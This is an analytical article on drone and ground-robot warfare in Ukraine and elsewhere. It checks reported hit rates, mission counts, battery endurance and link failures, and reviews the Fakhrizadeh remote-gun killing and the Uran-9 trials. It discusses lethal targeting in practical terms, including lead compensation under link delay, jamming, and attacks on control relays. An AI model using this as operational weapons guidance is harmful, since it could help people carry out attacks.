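The link often drops near the end of the flight even without jamming, because hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends. Jammers that protect a single vehicle or position typically reach 200 to 300 m, according to CSIS. Locking on earlier gives civilians more time to walk into the attack. At 100 km/h, a drone flies the last 300 m in 11 s, and somebody walking at 1.5 m/s covers 16 m in that time. If the operator locks on from 1 km and the link fails immediately, the drone flies for 36 s and the same person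 covers 54 m.

As with assisted aiming on a gun, the fast corrections no longer cross the radio link. CSIS says that FPV pilots face delays of two to three seconds. In that time, a truck at 40 km/h moves 22 to 33 m, so hitting it by hand would mostly be luck. That delay seems too long for a typical mission, since the analogue video that many cheap drones use normally adds less than a tenth of a second. It may describe a link with relays or heavy interference. Even with a fast link, a pilot has to hit a moving target using poor video that may cut out just before impact.

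### Does the hit rate add up?

Besides the rise in the success rate from about 10 to 20 per cent to about 70 to 80 per cent, CSIS reports that one or two drones are often enough for a target that used to take eight or nine. A simple formula connects the two claims:

expected drones per success = 1 / success rate

The formula assumes that every drone has the same chance of success and that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. The table applies it to the rates in the CSIS study.

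| Type of mission | Success rate | Expected drones per success |
|---|---|---|
| Typical small FPV drone | 10–15% | 6.7–10 |
| Without autonomous navigation, in the main comparison | 10–20% | 5–10 |
| Highly skilled operator | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| With autonomous navigation | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |

Eight or nine drones per target corresponds to a success rate of 11 to 12.5 per cent, near the bottom of the range for unassisted drones. One or two drones per target fits a rate of 70 to 80 per cent. The numbers are consistent, but this only weakly supports them, because the people CSIS interviewed may have worked out one figure from the other.

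CSIS also says that autonomous navigation makes success three to four times as likely. If assisted drones succeed 75 per cent of the time, this is true only when unassisted drones succeed about 20 per cent of the time. A rise from 15 to 75 per cent would be a fivefold increase, while a highly skilled operator who went from 40 to 75 per cent would less than double their success rate. If the best crews received the new modules first, some of the apparent improvement came from their skill.

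A bigger problem is that the two percentages may not be comparable. The higher one may be based only on drones that achieved a lock, and the lower one on every launch, in which case the comparison would exaggerate the benefit considerably. Before terminal guidance can help, a drone has to take off, reach the area and find a target, and the pilot has to lock on. If only 60 per cent of drones get that far, even perfect guidance would give a success rate of 60 per cent per launch. A rate of 75 per cent per launch requires at least three-quarters of the drones to get a lock. That might be possible with good drones and weak jamming, and VGI-9 has another mode that holds height, speed and direction through a jammed area.

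A hit also does not always disable the target. CSIS says that a drone with terminal guidance is likely to hit a tank or trench, but may miss a tank's most vulnerable point. If half of the hits disabled the target, disabling one target at a 75 per cent hit rate would take 2.7 drones on average, about twice the figure in the table.

Failures can also cluster on certain targets. Suppose each drone has a 28 per cent chance of hitting an easy target and a 2 per cent chance of hitting a well-protected one, and half of the targets are of each kind. An easy target then takes 3.6 drones on average and a protected one takes 50, so crews who never gave up would need an average of 27 drones per target. The formula gives only 6.7 if it is applied to the average success rate of 15 per cent. In practice, crews would give up on a protected target long before the fiftieth drone and attack something else.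 The number of drones per destroyed target then looks better because the hardest targets are no longer counted.

Several of the people CSIS interviewed, from different military organisations and companies, agreed on the success rates. Their agreement is some evidence for the rates, especially as soldiers have little reason to praise equipment that fails. But the study does not report the number of launches, locks or hits, or compare the same crews with and without the software. The interviewees may also have repeated the same estimate to one another.

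The figures also date from about 2024, when drones with this kind of software were rare. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones that year and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones, equal to about 0.5 per cent of production. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, assessed that neither side had deployed drones with AI at scale by May 2025, according to Army Technology. Rates from a few early users may not hold once ordinary units get the equipment and the enemy adapts to it.

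The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, published in 2026, still uses the CSIS hit rates. An up-to-date assessment would need the share of drones with terminal guidance, the number that locked onto a target, and the number that then lost the lock. It would also help to compare how often locks succeed on stationary and moving targets, since the software should make the most difference when the target moves.

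Even if terminal guidance only raised the success rate from 15 to 30 per cent, it would halve the number of drones needed per hit. The Fourth Law's module costs $50 to $100, so it would probably be worth the price.

### What half an hour of training can teach

CSIS reports a training time of 30 minutes to a day. This appears to cover only the autonomous functions, which its more detailed passages say take less than a day to learn. Drone schools still teach manual flying as well. ZIR's manufacturer says operators can learn the basics of its targeting system in a day and improve with practice.

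With VGI-9, the pilot still flies manually to the target area, watches for interference and decides when to lock on. An FPV pilot controls height, tilt, direction and power by hand with little help from the aircraft, whereas a commercial camera drone steadies itself. Somebody who has only practised locking on could easily crash before getting within sight of a target.

Pilots also still have to judge targets. They must recognise a vehicle in a poor picture, notice people nearby and anticipate where those people might be when the drone arrives. Terminal guidance makes some of this harder because the pilot has to decide earlier. CSIS gives no figure for how long it takes to train pilots to make these judgements. If an army shortened its courses because flying had become easier, its pilots might hit more often but choose worse targets.

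The Fourth Law hopes to automate more of the flight, so that a pilot would only launch the drone and set a point on a map. This would remove the need for much of the flying skill still required, but the software would have to recognise targets without a pilot searching the video. When CSIS spoke to the company, it was still testing or developing most of the functions this requires.

The Lyutyi, a long-range drone that Ukraine uses against Russian oil refineries, can fly parts of its route by itself, but CSIS reports that the final approach is mainly manual. One operator described receiving a 15- to 20-page plan before each mission, with details of air defences and a minute-by-minute schedule. To hit a target more than 1,250 km away, he has to approach against the wind and avoid pipes and other structures.

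## Ground robots in combat use: driving, power and crews

Driving is harder to automate than flying, especially near a front line. A ground robot taking water to a trench has to get past craters, fallen trees, wrecked vehicles, mud and mines. Drifting two metres off course is usually harmless for an aircraft but may put a ground robot in a ditch.

People therefore still drive most ground robots by hand. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the robots' autonomy tends to cover single tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions for the operator. Autonomous driving is very hard even for taxis, which can rely on traffic laws and fairly consistent road markings, and a battlefield has neither. A computer powerful enough to drive a robot across a battlefield would either be on board, which makes the robot more expensive, or be elsewhere, which makes the robot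 depend on its radio link again.

### Mud, ditches and a low camera

Most ground robots have wheels or tracks, which are cheap, simple and easy to repair. These robots can't climb, jump or wade as a soldier can. Shelling makes the ground harder to drive on and harder for software to interpret, because a ploughed-up road starts to look like the field beside it. Noone (2026) writes in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* that even drones with the latest machine vision struggle to cross the churned-up ground between the armies, although the sensors they need are getting cheaper.

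The operator's view is poor too. The camera sits low on the vehicle, as Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026) points out, while a reconnaissance drone can show the same ground from above. If a trench 1 m wide crosses the robot's path 10 m ahead, a camera half a metre off the ground shows only the top 5 cm of the far wall, which the operator could mistake for a rut or a shadow. A driver whose eyes are 2 m up would see 20 cm, and a drone overhead would show the bottom. The drone solves the problem, but somebody has to fly it, so one robot may need two people.

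Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, says ground robots are harder to jam than aerial drones, but the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal says hills and vegetation make radio control much harder on the ground. Both could be true, since a hill can weaken the jammer's signal or the operator's, depending on which of them is behind it.

### The 20 km route

In late 2026 the Lava regiment, a drone and robot unit of the Ukrainian National Guard's Khartiia corps, sent a robot on a supply run, which the regiment called the first autonomous mission of its kind in combat. According to Censor.NET's *93% of route without operator*, software drove 93 per cent of the 20 km route, and an operator took over for a 1.4 km stretch.

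Later accounts left out that the operator intervened. OBOZ.UA's *Майже 20 км без оператора* relays a post in which the regiment claimed almost 20 km without an operator, and UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) describes the trip as free of operator intervention. All of the accounts present it as the first such mission, so they almost certainly mean the same trip. The software drove 18.6 km, which is fairly close to the regiment's figure.

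The supply robot followed a three-dimensional model of the route instead of finding its own way across unknown ground. A different robot had first driven the route and scanned it with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to build the model. As it drove, the supply robot used its cameras to look for the road, the verges and obstacles. The operator could correct the route and set a speed for each section.

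The Ukrainian robot needed a map made beforehand, like most of the self-driving ground systems in SIPRI's 2017 survey. Its drive in a war zone was new, but it was a single trip, and the regiment hasn't said how many attempts it made.

The scanning robot has to cross the same dangerous 20 km, presumably with a person driving it, so the scan is worthwhile only if other robots use the route several times before it changes. A new crater won't be in the model, so those robots have to detect it with their cameras. The cameras probably won't detect a buried mine.

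While the software drove, the crew monitored the robot and stood ready to take over. Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's ground-robot battalion, said the operator "stops being a driver and becomes a dispatcher". His unit says this lets operators concentrate on mines and on FPV drones waiting in ambush. These statements describe what the software makes possible, and the regiment has not published a record of what each person did during the trip. It is plausible that the software eases the operator's work, since the corps told Interfax-Ukraine that driving by hand takes many hours of concentration and any mistake can be fatal to the mission. At an average of 8 km/h, a 20 km trip takes two and a half hours.

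Kopach wants one dispatcher to run several robots. If the robot's speed was constant and it needed its operator's attention only during the 1.4 km, the fan-out formula gives 18.6/1.4 + 1, or about 14 robots. But if the dispatcher spends the rest of the trip looking for drones and mines around each robot, the neglect time is close to zero, and one person can still run only about one robot. To run several robots per dispatcher, the regiment would need other people or other software to watch for these threats.

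### Counting the missions

Most ground-robot missions are much more routine than this one. Ukrainian units log supply and evacuation trips in DELTA, the armed forces' digital combat system, and the defence ministry publishes monthly totals. The table uses the ministry's figures as reported in Slovo i Dilo's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026).

| Month, 2026 | Missions | Total since 1 January |
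|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 7,511 |
| February | 7,960 | 15,471 |
| March | 9,072 | 24,543 |
| April | 11,028 | 35,571 |
| May | 14,059 | 49,630 |
| June | 16,663 | 66,293 |
| July | 19,935 | 86,228 |
| August | 25,136 | 111,364 |
| September | 28,491 | 139,855 |
| October | 31,398 | 171,253 |

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026) gave an August figure of 25,143, which the ministry has since lowered by seven. Defence24 cites a ministry total of nearly 168,000 by 19 October, which is higher than the table implies. That total probably includes December 2025, when logging began.

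The ministry's figure for the first quarter is 24,543 missions, which KATC (2026), an American television station, rounds to 24,500. President Zelensky spoke in April of "more than 22,000" in three months, according to *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, a CNN report by Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko. His figure is consistent with the ministry's, and may be lower because he used a tally from before the ministry finished verifying March. He is less likely to have meant a different three-month period, since one that ran to mid-April would contain about 26,000 missions.

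UA.News attributes the August count to the National Guard, while the ministry attributes it to the Defence Forces as a whole. UA.News gives the same January and August figures as the ministry, so it appears to have attributed the national total to the National Guard because its story was about a National Guard regiment.

Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* describes March's 9,000 missions as the work of robots armed with explosives, machine guns or rockets, but the ministry's count for March covers only logistics and evacuation. UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* similarly refers to more than 20,000 "combat missions" in the first quarter. Readers of either article would greatly overestimate how often robots fight.

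The table covers only supply and evacuation trips, so it can't show what share of all robot missions involved combat. That share must be small. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* says that most missions are supply and evacuation and that soldiers have carried out "dozens" of assaults with robots. Even 100 assaults would equal less than 0.1 per cent of the trips logged by the end of August. Including mine-laying and guarding positions would raise the share, but no total is available for either.

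The ministry doesn't separate supply from evacuation. Evacuation is probably the much smaller part, because UA.News reports that robots carry out at most 0.3 per cent of all medical evacuations. Robots matter more for supply. Kirichenko cites a November 2025 BBC report that they delivered up to 90 per cent of the supplies reaching front-line positions around Pokrovsk.

The counts have grown partly because units now have a reason to report their missions. Infobae's *Los drones terrestres ucranianos cumplieron en octubre 31.398 misiones en la guerra* (2026) explains that under the ministry's ePoints scheme, units earn points for robot missions and exchange the points for more equipment. The ministry reported 2,900 missions for November 2025. In December it began logging missions in DELTA, and ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026) reports that 82 units joined and had 4,300 missions verified within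 two weeks, a rate of more than 9,000 a month. Units probably began to report trips they had not bothered to record before, since robots are unlikely to have tripled their work in a few weeks.

Later growth is harder to explain as an effect of reporting. KATC wrote in the spring that 167 units had fully integrated ground robots, and the monthly count has more than tripled since March. UNITED24 Media attributes the rise partly to larger purchases of robots. Specialists from Brave1 verify the missions, according to UA.News' *For the first time, the Defense Forces' ground units carried out more*. This check should catch invented trips, but Brave1 is not independent of the government. A 2 km trip also counts as one mission, the same as a 20 km trip.

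### Power

How long a ground robot's battery lasts depends mainly on how much of the time the robot moves:

endurance = stored energy / (idle power + share of time moving × extra power when moving)

This example uses a robot with a 3,000 watt-hour battery that draws 50 W when standing still and another 950 W when driving. These are round numbers and don't describe a particular machine. The last column shows the same robot with a satellite terminal and a better computer, which together draw another 50 W all the time.

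| Share of time moving | Endurance at 50 W idle | Endurance at 100 W idle |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 h | 2.9 h |
| 10% | 20.7 h | 15.4 h |
| 1% | 50.4 h | 27.4 h |
| 0% | 60.0 h | 30.0 h |

The extra electronics hardly reduce the endurance of a robot that drives all the time, but they halve the endurance of one that stands guard. Designers could therefore add a powerful driving computer to a supply robot with little loss of range. On a guard robot, the same computer would need to switch off when the robot wasn't moving.

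The robot also needs energy for the return trip. Suppose the position is 8 km away and the robot drives at 8 km/h. Each leg takes an hour and uses 1,000 watt-hours, which leaves 1,000 watt-hours at the position, enough to stand there for 20 hours rather than 60. If mud raises the extra driving power by half on the way back, the return leg takes 1,475 watt-hours and the robot stops about 2.6 km short. A reserve of 1,500 watt-hours would prevent this but cut the time at the position to 10 hours. The operator has to choose the reserve before knowing how bad the mud will be or whether the robot will need a detour.

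A robot that blows itself up needs no power reserve for a return trip. One such robot, the Ratel S, can run for 40 to 50 minutes at an average speed or up to two hours at a slower one, according to the project spokesperson quoted in Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones* (2024). Driving slowly saves power but doesn't necessarily increase the robot's range. If the robot lasts 45 minutes at the average speed, a two-hour run covers more ground only if its speed is more than three-eighths of the average. The longer run also gives the enemy more time to find the robot.

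Deccan Herald reports that most robots last about 24 hours before the battery dies or the enemy detects and destroys them. Because this figure covers both causes, a bigger battery might help some of these robots a lot and others not at all.

No report on these missions from the ministry, the units or the press shows software managing power well or choosing when to turn back. Such software may exist, since electric cars already estimate their remaining range, but the reports contain no evidence that it works in mud, in cold weather or on a route that changes under fire.

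### Forty-five days at one position

In late 2025, Ukraine's Third Army Corps announced that a robot with a machine gun had held a front-line position for 45 days. Mykola Zinkevych, a commander in the corps, said that only the robot was at the position. Kirichenko, who reports the claim, cautions that the corps is its only source.

The robot needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. CNN reports the same interval for light maintenance and a battery recharge. That is about 22 services over 45 days. Neither account includes who serviced the robot or where. If soldiers went to the robot, they crossed some of the most dangerous ground on the front each time. If the robot drove back, its position was empty during each service unless another robot filled in.

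The illustrative robot above could stay in place for 48 hours if it moved for less than half an hour in that time and somebody brought it power, but not if it also had to drive 8 km each way on the same battery.

Servicing the robot probably took less labour than operating it. A gun that fires only on a human command needs someone watching its video feed. Keeping one operator on duty for all 45 days would take 1,080 hours, or 135 eight-hour shifts. If each of the 22 services took two people three hours, servicing would add 132 hours, for a total of about 1,200. Two soldiers living in a trench for the same period would spend 2,160 hours there. On these assumptions, the robot saves a little under half of the labour, but its main effect is to reduce how much of that labour people do within reach of Russian infantry.

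The assumptions leave out the people who repaired the robot, maintained its link or flew drones to watch its surroundings. Another assumption is that one operator can watch a nearly static picture for eight hours and still notice a man crawling through grass. In *Ukrajinska jedinica koja se sastoji isključivo od robota odnijela je svoju prvu*, a translated Forbes article, David Axe argues that guarding a trench requires constant attention, which is hard to sustain through a robot's sensors from far away.

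### Assaults without infantry

An assault is shorter than a guard mission, but it demands more driving and more decisions under fire. In December 2024, the Khartiia brigade, after which the corps is named, claimed to have carried out the first assault by uncrewed machines alone, near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv. Its spokesman, Volodymyr Dehtiarov, said on television that dozens of machines took part. They included ground robots with machine guns, robots for laying and clearing mines, FPV drones, and surveillance drones. In a statement published by Весь Харьков, the brigade said the aim was to create conditions for its troops to advance, and stressed how much planning the operation took.

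The brigade's operators controlled the machines remotely, but the brigade did not say how many operators there were or how much the software did. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Conducts Attack with Solely UGVs and FPV Drones* says the attack destroyed Russian positions and that the spokesman confirmed it. The Institute for the Study of War also relied on the spokesman when it reported the attack, so neither report provides independent confirmation. The brigade did not report its losses or what eventually stopped the machines. Axe wrote that it was unclear whether the brigade had tried to hold the ground.

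The position whose capture Zelensky announced in April 2026 had fallen the previous summer, in the Kharkiv region. Zinkevych commanded the attack, and pilots miles behind the front controlled every vehicle. According to Deccan Herald, each ground robot carried 66 pounds (30 kg) of explosives. An aerial drone dropped a bomb to clear a path, then one robot drove in and blew itself up while the other robots held back and kept watch. Two Russian soldiers then raised a cardboard sign saying that they wanted to surrender, and walked to Ukrainian lines.

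A video shows the assault, so the surrender is better documented than anything at Lyptsi. Kottasová and colleagues nevertheless say it is hard to corroborate the claim that this was the first time robots and drones had stormed a position and taken prisoners without infantry. Nothing appears to have stopped the machines, but the defenders gave up after a single explosion on the ground. A larger or more determined garrison might have forced the operators to use up the remaining robots. According to Deccan Herald, soldiers still have to move in after a robot clears a trench, to hold it or at least to change batteries.

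The largest reported attack seems to have gone badly. According to Russian channels, Ukraine's Third Army Corps sent 28 ground robots against positions near Lyman in late October 2026. Eighteen carried two single-shot grenade launchers each, for a total of 36 shots, and could not reload during the attack. Two others had automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried explosives.

According to the Russian account, reconnaissance spotted the robots, and FPV drones and drones dropping munitions destroyed them. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, accepts that the Russian drones won. 24h's *Ukraine tung 28 robot lao vào phòng tuyến Nga* (2026), which summarises his article, reports no clear evidence that any robots reached the Russian positions. But the figure of 28 comes from Russian sources, and the Ukrainian command had not confirmed the attack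 by 6 November. The accounts also disagree on the date and place. According to Defence24, it is still uncertain whether Ukrainian infantry or aerial drones took part.

Nobody has reported how many people controlled the 28 robots and, as in OFFSET, the number of machines is a poor guide to the size of the crew. If each robot had its own driver, the attack needed 28 drivers, plus anyone who flew drones, planned the routes or prepared the vehicles. With fewer drivers, some robots would have stood still in full view of Russian drones while their operators dealt with others.

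Smaller attacks have had better reported results. Noone describes one north of Dobropillya in which operators used three aerial drones and two robots with heavy machine guns to kill a five-man Russian squad that had slipped behind Ukrainian lines. In Antena 3's *Imagini în premieră*, Ukraine's 33rd assault regiment says it attacked with ground robots carrying the same kind of weapon and that all of them returned. Russia's defence ministry acknowledged that Ukraine had used two machine-gun robots near Orikhiv. Antena 3 does not make clear whether this was the regiment's attack. If it was, this is a rare case of both sides confirming a robot assault.

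The 3rd Army Corps has also tried to avoid the long drive to the enemy. In a September operation, according to Defence24, heavy drones carried ground robots behind Russian lines. In the same operation, operators fired grenade launchers from robots and then blew the robots up inside the fortifications. Airlifting a robot gets it past the mud and mines and saves most of its battery, but limits its weight to what a drone can lift and makes a return trip unlikely.

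### How long the robots last

Even supply robots are easy targets. In August 2026, a commander in the Khartiia corps said that robots near Kupiansk were lasting three or four missions, down from 12 to 15, and blamed FPV drones and mines (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”*). If these averages are right, the chance of losing a robot on any one mission has risen from about 7 or 8 per cent to between 25 and 33 per cent.

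These figures come from one commander on one part of the front and probably don't apply everywhere. If all robots lasted three or four missions, October's 31,398 missions would have used up between 7,800 and 10,500 robots. That is more than the supply expected by Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, of 25,000 new robots in the first half of 2026, or about 4,200 a month. Deliveries may have grown since, but the simplest explanation for the gap is that robots survive longer on quieter routes.

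A ground robot costs between about $1,000 and $64,000, according to UNIAN, citing the Associated Press. A $15,000 robot that lasts 12 to 15 missions costs $1,000 to $1,250 per mission, while one that lasts three or four costs $3,750 to $5,000. An army will readily pay that to avoid sending a soldier with the ammunition. But a platoon commander told the agency that the cost adds up when the enemy destroys three or four robots in a week, and that wounded soldiers don't always agree to ride on one. Their reluctance is understandable at a loss rate of one in four, even though a patient is aboard only for the return leg and being carried out by other soldiers is dangerous too.

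The Khartiia commander compared the present machines to Persian elephants and said the army needed Arabian steeds, presumably meaning something faster and more agile. A faster robot would give drones less time to find and hit it, but it would use more power and be harder to drive by hand. The Lava regiment says its software could drive at speeds that human operators find very difficult. If it can do so on broken roads, it may do more to reduce robot losses than to reduce the number of operators needed.

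### Replacing infantry

Zinkevych told CNN that the goal was to replace a third of infantry with drones and robots in 2026. In a more cautious commentary, RAND expects robots to have their greatest effect in support roles for the foreseeable future, because bad terrain and fragile communication links matter less for a supply run than for an assault. RAND also notes that remote operation does not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs, although the operator survives when the robot is destroyed.

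The mission counts support RAND's view of where robots are useful now. They don't show what robots could do in an assault, since commanders may have had too few armed robots to try it often. Better evidence for the caution is that the successful assaults were against small groups and that no published account shows robots taking a position and then holding it without soldiers.

Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told CNN that ground drones would probably struggle to hold territory, and likened them to tanks without infantry support. Kirichenko argues that soldiers still have to clear and hold ground when small Russian groups push into a town. The Dobropillya attack weakens this argument a little, because machines killed an infiltrating squad in a few small buildings. But a tracked robot can't search a cellar or climb stairs to check that nobody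 is left.

Robot crews are still in danger even when infantry are removed from the trenches. A Ukrainian soldier with the call sign Akim directs robot missions from a basement near Kostiantynivka, less than 10 km from the front. According to RAND's commentary, the enemy can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 km.

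## Cases of slow, jammed and cut links

Distance weakens radio links and hills block them, which is partly why robot crews stay within range of enemy drones. A satellite can carry an operator's commands from another country, and a cable can carry them despite jamming, but these links can fail too. The harm from a failure depends on what the operator can still see and what the robot does without new orders.

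### Six kinds of failure

| Failure | What the operator sees | What the robot still does |
|---|---|---|
| Steady delay | A smooth picture that is always old by the same amount | Carries out every command, late |
| Varying delay | A picture that freezes and jumps | Carries out commands at unpredictable moments, sometimes several at once |
| Lost picture | A black or frozen screen | Carries out any commands that still get through |
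| Jamming | A picture that breaks up or disappears, and controls that stop working | Steadies itself with its own sensors, then follows its link-loss behaviour |
| False navigation signals | A clear picture, but the wrong position on the map | Travels accurately to the wrong place |
| Destroyed relay or control post | Every robot that used the relay goes silent together; if the post is hit, there may be no operator left | Works normally, but has no orders |

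A steady delay is the easiest of these for the operator to handle. The operator can learn how old the picture is, and the tracking model can be used to predict roughly which tasks the delay will spoil. When the delay varies, an operator who is unsure whether a command has arrived may send it again and make the robot move twice, unless the robot ignores late commands, as SWORDS reportedly did.

A frozen picture can be more dangerous than a black screen because the operator may not notice that the video has stopped. The last frame of an empty road looks just like a live view of one. If commands still get through, the operator may drive on, and a robot moving at 2 m/s covers 20 m in ten seconds.

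False navigation signals leave the video and controls working. If they shift a robot's estimated position by 200 m, a robot following waypoints will turn where there is no junction. An operator who knows the ground may notice that the video doesn't match the map, but nobody can make that comparison when the robot has lost its link and is returning on its own.

Operators also have to work out why a screen has gone black. The robot may be behind a hill, in a jammed area, out of power or destroyed, or the relay may have failed. Waiting helps if the robot is about to come out from behind the hill, but not if the relay has failed. When several robots lose contact together, the likely cause is a jammer or a failed relay, so somebody running six robots might find the fault sooner than somebody running one, but would then have six robots to recover.

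### A satellite delay of 1.6 seconds

The best-known case of a long delay is the assassination of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who headed Iran's military nuclear programme. On 27 November 2020, a gunman in another country shot him by remote control on a road east of Tehran, using a machine gun mounted on a parked pickup truck. *The Scientist and the A.I.-Assisted, Remote-Control Killing Machine*, by Ronen Bergman and Farnaz Fassihi (New York Times, 18 September 2021), gives the fullest account, and Iran Times (2021) reprinted long passages from it.

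The gunman watched through cameras on the truck over a satellite link. Bergman and Fassihi give an estimate of 1.6 s for the pictures to reach the gunman and the response to reach the gun, excluding the gunman's reaction time. They report that software compensated for the delay, the shaking from recoil, and the car's speed.

The estimate is physically plausible. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite, 36,000 km above the equator, and back down. If the link used one, sending the picture and returning the command would take about half a second in total. Compressing, encrypting and relaying the video could account for the rest of the delay.

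At 30 km/h, a car moves 13 m in 1.6 s, or 22 m if the gunman also takes a second to decide. Software can aim ahead by the expected distance, but that distance is right only if the car keeps its speed. If the driver starts braking at 4 m/s² just after the camera records the picture, after 1.6 s the car is 5 m short of the predicted position, or about a car's length.

The location made aiming easier for the software because the convoy slowed for a speed bump just before it reached the truck. At 10 km/h, a car moves only 4.4 m in 1.6 s. At about the same moment, a stray dog began to cross the road. No software could have predicted this, and it might have made the driver brake or swerve.

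The first burst hit the front of the car below the windscreen, and it is unclear whether any of those bullets hit Fakhrizadeh. The car swerved and stopped. The gunman adjusted the aim and fired again, hitting him at least once in the shoulder. Fakhrizadeh got out and crouched behind the open door, where three more bullets hit him in the spine, according to the Iranian news agency Fars.

The only hits on Fakhrizadeh that the account clearly describes therefore came after the car had stopped, when the software no longer had to compensate for its speed. The gunman fired 15 bullets in less than a minute, which left time to see the result of one burst before firing the next. Ferrell's operators worked in much the same way with delayed robot arms in the 1960s. The case is good evidence that a gunman can hit a stopped target despite a 1.6 s delay, but it gives little support to the claim that software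 can overcome such a delay when the target is moving.

It is also unclear how the compensation worked. If software on the truck tracked the car through the truck's own camera, the delay affected only the moment of firing. If it instead shifted the aim by a calculated distance, any change in the car's speed could have made the shot miss. *Distance Killing*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, refers to "auto-targeted bullets", which could describe either method.

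Fakhrizadeh's wife was sitting inches away and the bullets missed her. Iranian investigators credited facial recognition, but a stationary car and good stabilisation are a likelier explanation, because facial recognition might help to identify a man but doesn't steady a gun. She later ran to her husband as he lay on the road. If she had done so at 3 m/s while the gun was still firing, she would have covered almost 5 m before an order to stop could take effect over the delayed link, even if the operator had reacted instantly.

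Most of this account comes from people the newspaper did not name. Viner notes in *Fakhrizadeh reportedly killed by Israeli robot* that they included officials in Israel, Iran and the United States, among them two intelligence officials who knew how the operation was planned and carried out. Israel Hayom's *Was AI used to assassinate Iranian nuclear mastermind* (2021) reports that Israel had not commented. Iran's foreign ministry dismissed the account's "Hollywood-style trappings", although Iranian officials had blamed a satellite-controlled gun soon after the killing.

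The Algemeiner's *Iran Says 'Smart Satellite-Controlled Machine Gun' Killed Top Nuclear Scientist* quotes one of those officials, Fadavi, who counted 13 shots rather than 15. It also quotes Yoav Galant, then an Israeli minister, who suggested that the people responsible for Fakhrizadeh's security were making excuses. Israeli intelligence had its own reason to welcome a story about a formidable weapon. Officials from countries hostile to each other agree that a remotely operated gun was used, so this is probably true, but no independent measurement supports the 1.6 s figure.

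### A robot that lost its operators in Syria

Russia tried the Uran-9, a ground robot the size of a small tank with a 30 mm cannon, in combat in Syria. In April 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a senior researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, told a conference in St Petersburg that it had performed badly. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* reports his findings, and Bendett (2018), in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*, analyses them.

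The designers meant the Uran-9 to work up to 3 km from its operators. Among low-rise buildings in Syria, the operators could control it only from an average of 300–500 m away. They lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half.

Neither Defence Blog nor Bendett mentions jamming. The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria* points out that hills and buildings disrupt the signal to a ground vehicle but not to a high-flying drone, so ordinary houses may have been enough to break the link. It adds that a control vehicle this close to the robot is likely to come under fire. Operators 500 m behind the robot are within range of many of the machine guns it was supposed to face for them.

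The published findings don't include the number of missions or hours, so they don't give a failure rate. Seventeen short losses might be respectable for a new machine over a thousand hours but would be very poor over ten. The long losses probably mattered more, because they could have lasted up to three hours in total, compared with at most 17 minutes for the short ones.

Task & Purpose also notes that it is unclear what "loss of control" meant. If the robot stopped, it became a stationary target. If it kept driving at 10 km/h, it would have travelled 167 m in a minute with nobody steering. UNITED24 Media's *From Hype to Humiliation* lists "limited autonomous capabilities if signal lost" among the robot's features, but this doesn't show whether they worked in Syria or whether the crews used them.

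The Uran-9 could also fire only when stationary, because its weapons, sights and sensors lacked stabilisation. Its operators had to halt it in view of the enemy, aim and fire before the link dropped, whereas a gunner inside a tank can keep fighting when the radio fails. The cannon also suffered six delays and one complete failure.

Bendett thinks observers could have predicted some of this. A publicity video showed the cannon firing only when the robot was stationary, on an open range with few obstacles. Radio links also work best on open ground, so a successful demonstration there was poor evidence of how far the robot could go in a town.

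Bendett calls the report a candid admission, but adds "if true". The report deserves more trust than most claims about military robots, because a defence ministry researcher had little to gain by criticising a Russian weapon that others had advertised for two years.

Anisimov concluded that uncrewed systems could not take part effectively in combat for another 10 to 15 years. He proposed using them once, against stationary and well-defended targets, with repair crews close by. Ukrainian units have used armed ground robots well before 2028, the earliest date in his forecast. But the robot that drove into a Russian position and blew itself up in the summer of 2025 was used more or less as he had proposed.

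Anisimov's remedies included secure communication channels, which keep the operator in control for longer, and navigation systems that still work when satellite navigation fails, which make the robot more useful once the operator has lost control. He expected Russian development to continue towards robots that could operate autonomously when needed.

### The towers on the Gaza border

Israel installed machine guns on the Gaza border that soldiers fired from nearby bases, so distance was not the problem. Michigan Public's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016) describes a windowless room at Nahal Oz where soldiers watched screens around the clock. One post near there had a camera and a machine gun, which soldiers controlled from an observation room a couple of miles away. According to Israel Defense's *Courage Under Fire*, the soldiers who watched the border sometimes fired such guns themselves.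 The Independent's *The ‘kamikaze’ weapons Israel’s soldiers will fear most in Gaza* reports surveillance towers roughly every 2 km along the fence.

Hamas attacked this system at about 6:30 a.m. on 7 October 2023, as its fighters began to break through the fence. It used small commercial drones to drop explosives on the towers. The New York Times' *How Hamas Attacked Israel’s Communications Towers* reports coordinated attacks on at least four communications towers. C4ISRNET's *Hamas drones helped catch Israel off guard, experts say* (2023) describes two videos released by Hamas's military wing. One shows a drone dropping a charge on the generators at a communications tower, and the other appears to show the same type of munition blowing up a gun turret on an observation post.

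Carchidi (2023), in *The October 7 Hamas attack*, writes that the attackers also used snipers, who concentrated on cameras and exposed ammunition boxes, and jamming, which kept the headquarters responsible for the area from sending an alert. Bohbot (2024), in *Hamas and Hezbollah’s drone warfare poses new threats to Israel's security*, says that the drone strikes blinded the observation crews.

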